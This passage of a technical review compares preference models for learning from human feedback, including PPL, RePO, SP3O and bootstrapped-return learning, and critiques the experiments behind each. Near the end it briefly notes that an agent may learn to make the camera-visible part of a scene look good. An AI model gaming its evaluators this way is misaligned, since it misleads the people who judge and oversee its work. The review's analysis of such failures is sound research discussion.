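PPL's lead over CPL grew from 17 and 21 points with one policy to 23 and 26 with two. Much of the lead came from Bin Picking, where PPL was about 60 points ahead. On the other five tasks, the lead grew from 9 and 13 points to 16 and 18. This fits the idea that knowing which policy produced a segment helps more when the policies differ, but PPL was already well ahead with only one policy.

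The PPL team largely followed Hejna and colleagues' labelling procedure, which ignores the behaviour policy. The simulated raters therefore judged segments by CPL's model, so PPL's better results can't have come from describing the raters more accurately.

The advantage also disappeared on the original CPL datasets, where PPL averaged 65.0 per cent with dense comparisons and 63.1 with sparse ones, while the team's rerun of CPL averaged 64.0 and 61.9. Unlike the original datasets, the new recordings included what the robot did after succeeding, which Hejna and colleagues' code had cut out. Tuning may also have contributed. The paper lists a dropout rate of 0.25 for the rerun of CPL but zero for the other offline experiments, so CPL may have lost some protection against overfitting in those experiments. On the new data, CPL did worse on average than SFT, which only imitates.

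An ablation provides better evidence for policy labels. Replacing the true labels with the pretended ones made little difference when the segments came from one policy but substantially lowered performance when they came from two. Because the preferences did not depend on which policy produced a segment, the labels must have helped in some other way, perhaps by distinguishing each policy's underlying behavior from the noise in its actions.

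When an agent collects its own data during training, the policy that produced each segment is always known. In that setting, PPL learned five tasks from scratch about as well as PEBBLE, a two-stage method that first explores without any feedback. PPL used 8.8 per cent as many parameters as PEBBLE.

### RePO and language models

In June 2026, a team that included two of the PPL researchers extended the idea to text in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. Their method, regret-based preference optimization (RePO), adds a reference policy. The score of an answer is

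α Σ {log[π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_ref(aₜ|sₜ)] − Dₜ}

where Dₜ is the average of log[π_b/π] over the tokens that come after token t. The loss is the usual cross-entropy on the difference between two scores. Without Dₜ, it would be the DPO loss.

The researchers concede that likelihood mismatch, as PPL described it, doesn't arise in text, because adding a token always has the same result and a learner can't mistake a weak policy for bad luck. They argue instead from psychology that when people read an unfinished piece of reasoning, they imagine how it will continue and compare it with what the writer could have done. But the main experiments used complete answers, so there was no continuation to imagine.

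People did not label the data either. For general questions, four Qwen models answered each prompt and GPT-5-mini scored the answers, which gave about 16,000 pairs. For mathematics, a program checked one Qwen model's solutions, which gave about 63,000 pairs. The table compares RePO with DPO and with KTO, which learns from answers marked individually as good or bad. "RePO, no labels" treats the source as if it had always chosen the recorded token. The first two scores are win rates judged by other language models, with AlpacaEval 2 adjusted for length, and the last two are percentages of maths problems solved.

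| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B: DPO | 23.9 | 23.4 | 77.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: KTO | 34.7 | 30.4 | 79.7 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: RePO | 36.6 | 27.1 | 80.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: RePO, no labels | 35.0 | 26.6 | 80.7 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3-4B: DPO | 32.9 | 44.5 | 87.9 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3-4B: KTO | 52.3 | 63.9 | 90.8 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3-4B: RePO | 55.1 | 60.1 | 90.6 | 65.5 |
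| Qwen3-4B: RePO, no labels | 51.7 | 59.9 | 91.1 | 65.7 |

RePO beat DPO on all of these tests and was about level with KTO, which is not based on regret. In repeated runs of the maths tests with five random seeds, KTO beat RePO on all five benchmarks with the larger model.

The comparison with DPO in mathematics is also shaky. Only RePO's training settings were tuned, and its learning rate ended up ten times that of the other methods. In addition, one table gives DPO a score of 56.7 on MATH with the larger model, while another gives 63.7. The higher score would shrink RePO's lead from 9 points to 2.

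RePO did about as well without policy labels, as we would expect from the formula. When recorded tokens stand in for the future, the labels again add only a fixed amount to each comparison. The remaining effect is extra weight on later tokens. In a 100-token answer, this extra weight is zero for the first token and about 5.2 for the last. A maths solution usually ends with its answer, so this weighting might help whether or not people judge by regret.

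It could also explain another result. The team cut the last 16 to 80 tokens off correct solutions and added 31,500 pairs in which the complete solution was preferred to the shortened one. This raised DPO's score on GSM8K from 72.6 to 77.7 with the smaller model, while RePO's barely changed, from 80.5 to 80.3. The researchers conclude that regret already contains the human preference for finished reasoning. But the two versions of a solution differ only in the missing ending, so the extra pairs teach DPO to make endings more probable, which RePO's weights already largely do.

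### SP3O and the agent's own prospects

Assmus and colleagues (August 2026) also make the score depend on the agent's future performance, but they drop the comparison with optimal behaviour. In their preference model, a segment of L steps has the score

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴸ⁻²r_L₋₁ + γᴸ⁻¹[Q_b(s_L, a_L) + ξ]

where ξ is the rater's error in estimating the value of the last action. This is a form of bootstrapped return, partial return plus an estimate of what comes next. The future counts once, instead of at every step as in PPL. (The paper's formula for the regret model has the wrong sign, so it would favour the segment with *more* regret.)

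The SP3O algorithm trains a policy without a reward model or a critic. Raters compare random pairs of segments from the current policy's trajectories. SP3O inverts the logistic rule to turn the frequency of each answer into a difference in score, so a 73 per cent preference becomes a difference of 1. It then makes the actions in the better segments more probable, limiting the size of the change as PPO does. Unlike CPL, SP3O needs new answers throughout training. In the robot experiments, it used 50 answers for every pair.

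Assmus and colleagues also show how segment length affects accuracy. If the raters see N steps in total and ξ is never larger than ν, then with probability 1 − δ the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

[1/(1 − γ)] √(L log(2/δ)/N) + γᴸ⁻¹ν

Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, which increases the bound's first term, but they also delay the point at which the rater has to guess, which reduces the second. With γ at 0.99, going from 5 steps to 50 multiplies the first term by 3.2 and reduces the second from 0.96ν to 0.61ν. In tests on a simulated running robot, the best segment length increased with the total number of steps shown, as the bound suggests.

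In three simulated robot tasks, SP3O with the best of three segment lengths outperformed an online version of DPO and two other methods when episodes were longest. However, the simulated rater calculated the value of the last action from the rewards the agent later collected, which a person watching the clip couldn't know. The researchers also trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using a classifier to compare single sentences. SP3O again outperformed online DPO, but a sentence's toxicity doesn't measure the quality of what follows. Neither experiment included CPL or PPL, so neither shows which preference model works better.

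### What a person could report

The disagreement is partly about what "regret" means. Knox and colleagues use it for the quality of the decisions in a segment, while the PPL paper uses it for the gap between the best possible result and what this agent can expect. PPL's plain-language summary adds a third meaning, how much a person might wish they had acted differently.

The three preference models ask different things of the rater, and they disagree most clearly about two identical clips from different agents.

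| Preference model | What the rater has to estimate | Identical clips from a weak and a strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | The best possible future | A tie |
| Behaviour-policy regret | The best possible future and this agent's future | Prefers the strong agent's clip |
| SP3O's model | This agent's future | Prefers the strong agent's clip |

A person who sees only the clips has no reason to prefer one of two identical ones. In the corridor, the soft-optimal agent and the coin-tosser produce identical clips when both go right in cell 3, yet soft behaviour-policy regret predicts a 90 per cent preference. In PPL, the algorithm scores each segment using its policy label, which the rater never sees.

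At best, the rater can guess the agent's ability from the clip. Suppose the rater initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be the coin-tosser or one that always goes right, then sees it go right twice. The coin-tosser goes right twice a quarter of the time, so the chance that the agent is the coin-tosser falls to 20 per cent. Longer clips would reveal more. But this estimate depends only on the clip, so it can't match the true behaviour policy in every case. It also overlaps with ordinary regret, since visible mistakes both count as bad decisions and suggest a weak agent. Behaviour-policy regret is also the most demanding of the three, because the rater must know the best policy and predict the behaviour policy.

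The human data from the delivery game can't show which policy people measure regret against, because Knox and colleagues valued the end of each drive under optimal driving and didn't test whether a weaker driver's values would have fitted better. The subjects also gave some weight to the start of each drive, which SP3O's model ignores.

A direct test would show people the same clips and vary what they know about the driver. At the fork, half the raters could learn that the driver is a novice who gets lost on short cuts. This shouldn't change people's answers if they judge by ordinary regret, but they should switch to the main road if they judge by either of the other models. A second test could separate those two models with one expert driver and different starting points. If an optimal agent walks from cell 0 to cell 2 in one clip and from cell 2 to cell 4 in another, behaviour-policy regret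 predicts a tie, while SP3O's model predicts an 88 per cent preference for the second walk.

The answer would affect how developers collect data. If knowing who is driving changes people's choices, developers who mix recordings from several policies would need to tell raters which policy they are watching and record this for the algorithm. Showing clips from only one policy would prevent conflicting answers, but if that policy is the novice, every answer will still favour the main road.

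## When the rater is wrong about the environment

Raters who consider what would happen after a clip rely on their beliefs about how the environment works. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy object that these beliefs are often wrong, since people build AI systems partly for help with decisions they can't make well themselves. If the learner assumes that its raters judge by regret, it will mistake their errors about the environment for part of what they want.

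### The treasure grid

In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly and gets a small penalty for every step. The treasure is on the right. In clip A, the robot takes one step left, and in clip B it takes two steps right. Clip B looks better unless the rater believes the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 1 of the corridor and the treasure is in cell 5. If the robot goes left from cell 0, it hits a wall and stays in cell 0, but the rater believes this move leads straight to cell 5.

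| Cell | True V\* | Value in the rater's mind | Best move in the rater's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | −1 | Left |
| 1 | −4 | −2 | Left |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | Either |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | Right |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | Right |

Clip A has a regret of 2 and clip B a regret of 0, so a rater who knows the corridor prefers B with 88 per cent probability. The mistaken rater reverses the two regrets and so prefers A with 88 per cent probability. The partial return model predicts a 73 per cent preference for A whatever the rater believes.

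Suppose the learner uses a model of the corridor that includes the wall, and assumes the rater does too. It then has to find a reward function that makes going left in cell 0 optimal, even though the wall blocks the move. With γ at 0.9, one reward function that fits all of the rater's regrets gives −1 for every ordinary step but −0.1 for pushing against the left wall. Pushing forever then has a discounted return of −1, exactly what the rater expected from the short cut. An agent trained on this reward stays at the wrong end of the corridor, although the rater wanted it to reach the treasure.

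### Fitting a reward and a value function together

Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters judge by bootstrapped return, which is the partial return plus the rater's own estimate of what comes next:

g(σ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

V doesn't have to be correct. The learner fits r and V together, using the usual logistic rule and loss.

Clips that end in the same cell let the learner separate r from V, because V cancels. If the mistaken rater compares a walk from cell 1 to cell 0 with a longer one from cell 2 to cell 0, only the extra step matters. The rater prefers the shorter walk 73 per cent of the time, so the learner infers that each step has a reward of −1. The rater also prefers going left from cell 1 to going right, with 88 per cent probability. Both moves have the same reward, so the learner concludes that the rater values cell 0 2 units more than cell 2.

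The developer can then discard V and train a policy on r in the real corridor, where the robot will go right. Similarly, in chess, a rater may favour clips in which the opponent loses a queen only because this usually helps to win. A learner should account for the queen's capture in V and assign reward only to winning.

The choice of clips still matters. If every clip had one step and both clips in a pair started in the same cell, the learner could set V to zero and explain the rater's false belief as a reward, as before.

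### Why the reward survives false beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy justify the model with two axioms. The first is that some reward function describes the rater's long-run goals, so given two uncertain, endless futures, the rater prefers the one with more expected reward. The second is that the rater prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the whole future they imagine starting with it. They imagine this future using some policy and some transition probabilities, either of which may be wrong. The clip's effect on the imagined future must also eventually fade.

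Under these axioms, their alignment theorem guarantees that some pair of functions r and V reproduces all the rater's preferences between clips through bootstrapped return, and that in every such pair, r ranks endless futures as the rater would.

The first part follows from the forgetting condition. The imagined future has the same average reward per step whatever clip it starts with. Subtracting this average from every reward makes the total over the endless future finite. That total is a sum over the clip plus an amount, V, that depends only on the clip's last state.

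For the second part, we compare only clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Suppose two reward functions both fit the rater's preferences, and each is rescaled so that its best step has a reward of 1 and its worst has 0. If they differ on some other step, its reward might be 0.7 under the first and 0.5 under the second. The rater could then compare a long clip that repeats this step with an equally long one in which 60 per cent of the steps are the best kind and the rest are the worst. The repeated step has the higher total reward under the first function but the lower under the second, so the two functions can't both fit. The original functions can therefore differ only by a scale factor and a constant, neither of which changes the ranking of endless futures.

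The mixed clip serves as a lottery, with proportions of time in place of probabilities. The argument therefore holds even if the rater never makes a mistake, whereas partial return fails in the noiseless gamble. But the proof counts any sequence of states and actions as a clip, including impossible ones, such as the robot in the corridor going right from cell 2 ten times in a row. With real clips, learners would probably have to rely on the logistic rule to find the size of each reward.

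### Two simulated raters with one goal

The researchers tested the method on a grid of 25 cells in which a robot should go to the top right corner and stay there. Two simulated raters shared this goal, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so that rater put a high value on all the corners. Both raters judged short random clips by bootstrapped return, with logistic noise.

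The learner recovered roughly the same reward function from both raters. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, about eight times as many as the delivery game supplied, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale where the goal has a reward of 1 and every other cell has a reward of 0. That is a lot of data for a modest result, since a function that gave 0 to every cell would have an error of only 0.2.

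Learning was slower still when the researchers multiplied the first rater's values by 2, 4 or 8, because differences in value then hid the differences in reward. Showing only pairs of clips that ended in the same cell sped up learning, especially when the values were large.

### Which raters each learner can handle

Marklund and Van Roy also worked out what happens when the learner uses the wrong preference model. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the rater's goals when the learner has unlimited data and the true transition probabilities.

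| How the rater judges | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Partial return is the special case of bootstrapped return in which V is zero everywhere. Bootstrapped return also handles regret based on correct beliefs, because the learner can set V to zero and use A\* as the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

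A learning algorithm based on the regret model can fail when the rater judges by partial return. Suppose an agent is in a good state, where staying brings a small penalty and leaving brings none, but leaving leads to a bad state where every step brings a large penalty. In one-step clips, the rater slightly prefers leaving, so the algorithm ranks leaving as the best action.

The third row limits the case for bootstrapped return. If raters judge by regret and have false beliefs, the learner can again fit their answers perfectly by setting V to zero and learning a reward for pushing against the wall. So the model separates goals from beliefs only if people judge by bootstrapped or partial return.

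That row describes an odd rater, one who scores an action by where it ought to lead even when the clip shows the robot stuck against a wall. Deterministic regret uses the state where the clip actually ends, and Marklund and Van Roy say their model could cover it by learning one more quantity for the starting state. They also suggest modelling raters who are unsure how the environment works and learn from the clips. Such a rater may well stop believing in the short cut after watching the robot hit the wall.

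### When a learner mistakes value for reward

The "No" in the bottom left of the table matters most in practice, because the standard method assumes partial return. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how severe the resulting error can be. If raters compare single moves from the same state by bootstrapped return, and these comparisons link all the states, the standard method learns V plus a constant and treats it as the reward. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of reward and value.

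In their example, an agent waits in an ordinary state until it can move to a middle state, which has a reward of −1. From there it can either stay or move on to the goal, which has a large reward, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 20. Each round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

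The middle state is valuable because it leads to the goal. If a learner counts a little of this value as reward and gives the middle state +1 instead of −1, staying there appears to earn 1 per step, while going round appears to earn only 0.21. The agent then stays in the middle state forever and actually gets −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that mixing value into reward to any fixed degree has this effect if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

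An exact A\* doesn't cause this problem because it already accounts for the change in value from one state to the next, so an agent gains nothing by standing still, whereas V gives it reward again at every step. However, the example was designed to be sensitive, with a rewarding state that the agent can rarely visit and a valuable but penalized one where it can remain. The researchers expect similar failures in realistic tasks but leave a general theorem to future work.

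### What CPL learns from a mistaken rater

CPL learns only a policy, so a rater's false belief about the environment is built into that policy. Suppose the mistaken rater judges pairs of one-step clips in the corridor by bootstrapped return, and both clips in each pair start in the same cell. The rater prefers going left in cell 1 with 88 per cent probability and pushing against the wall in cell 0 with 73 per cent probability. With α at 1, CPL learns a policy with these same probabilities, and the robot spends most of its time at the wrong end of the corridor.

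If the developer later discovers the mistake, they have no separate reward function to optimise again in the real corridor. They couldn't recover one from the policy even if they knew exactly what the rater believed, because a policy leaves one number per state undetermined, as Cao and colleagues proved. The developer would have to collect new answers. The SP3O method of Assmus and colleagues has a similar weakness, since it also trains the policy directly.

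*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* reports a CPL experiment in which simulated raters were wrong about the agent instead of the environment. The agent had to cross a small grid with cliffs, and some of its moves were random. The raters computed advantages using the share of random moves they believed the agent made. The table compares raters who expected no random moves with raters who knew the true share of them.

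| True share of random moves | Return, rater expects none | Return, rater knows the share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| 10% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 30% | −4.1 | −3.7 |
| 50% | −8.5 | −7.4 |

Raters who expected too few random moves taught the agents that made the most of them to walk too close to the cliffs. But the correct belief wasn't always best, and expecting too many random moves did more harm. When raters expected 10 per cent random moves from an agent that made none, its return fell from 7.9 to 3.5.

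### The price of the alternative, and the human evidence

Learning from bootstrapped return loses the simplicity that made CPL attractive, because the learner needs two functions instead of just a policy and the developer then has to run reinforcement learning on the reward. The model also assumes that the reward depends only on what the rater can see. If a camera misses part of the scene, an agent may learn to make the visible part look good.

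Knox and colleagues had already tried a model similar to bootstrapped return on the answers from the delivery game. This was their intermediate model, which counts the end of a clip but not the start. With every amount of human data, the regret model led to near-optimal driving at least as often as the intermediate model did. This isn't quite a test of bootstrapped return, because their algorithm calculated V\* from the learned reward and the true map, whereas Marklund and Van Roy let V be wrong. The quiz also asked what happens when the van drives into a house, so few subjects can have had seriously false beliefs about the map. The subjects gave reduced weight to the start of each drive, which puts them midway between the two models.

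Later work has discussed bootstrapped return more than it has tested it on people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, left it to future research.

There is better evidence that beliefs of some kind affect people's choices. In a study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, people compared pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, one showing a faster drive and the other a more cautious one, both legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. Those who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the third.

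Neither partial return nor ordinary regret predicts this difference, since the clips and the road were the same for everyone. A bootstrapped return could explain it, because V may depend on how well the rater expects the car to drive. Regret measured against a less capable driver could also explain it. The crash may also have made people more cautious in general.

The researchers recommend showing raters typical examples of the agent's current behaviour before asking for preferences. Developers can likewise correct raters' false beliefs about an environment with practice and a quiz, as in the delivery game. This is simpler than learning a second function, but it works only if someone already knows how the environment behaves.
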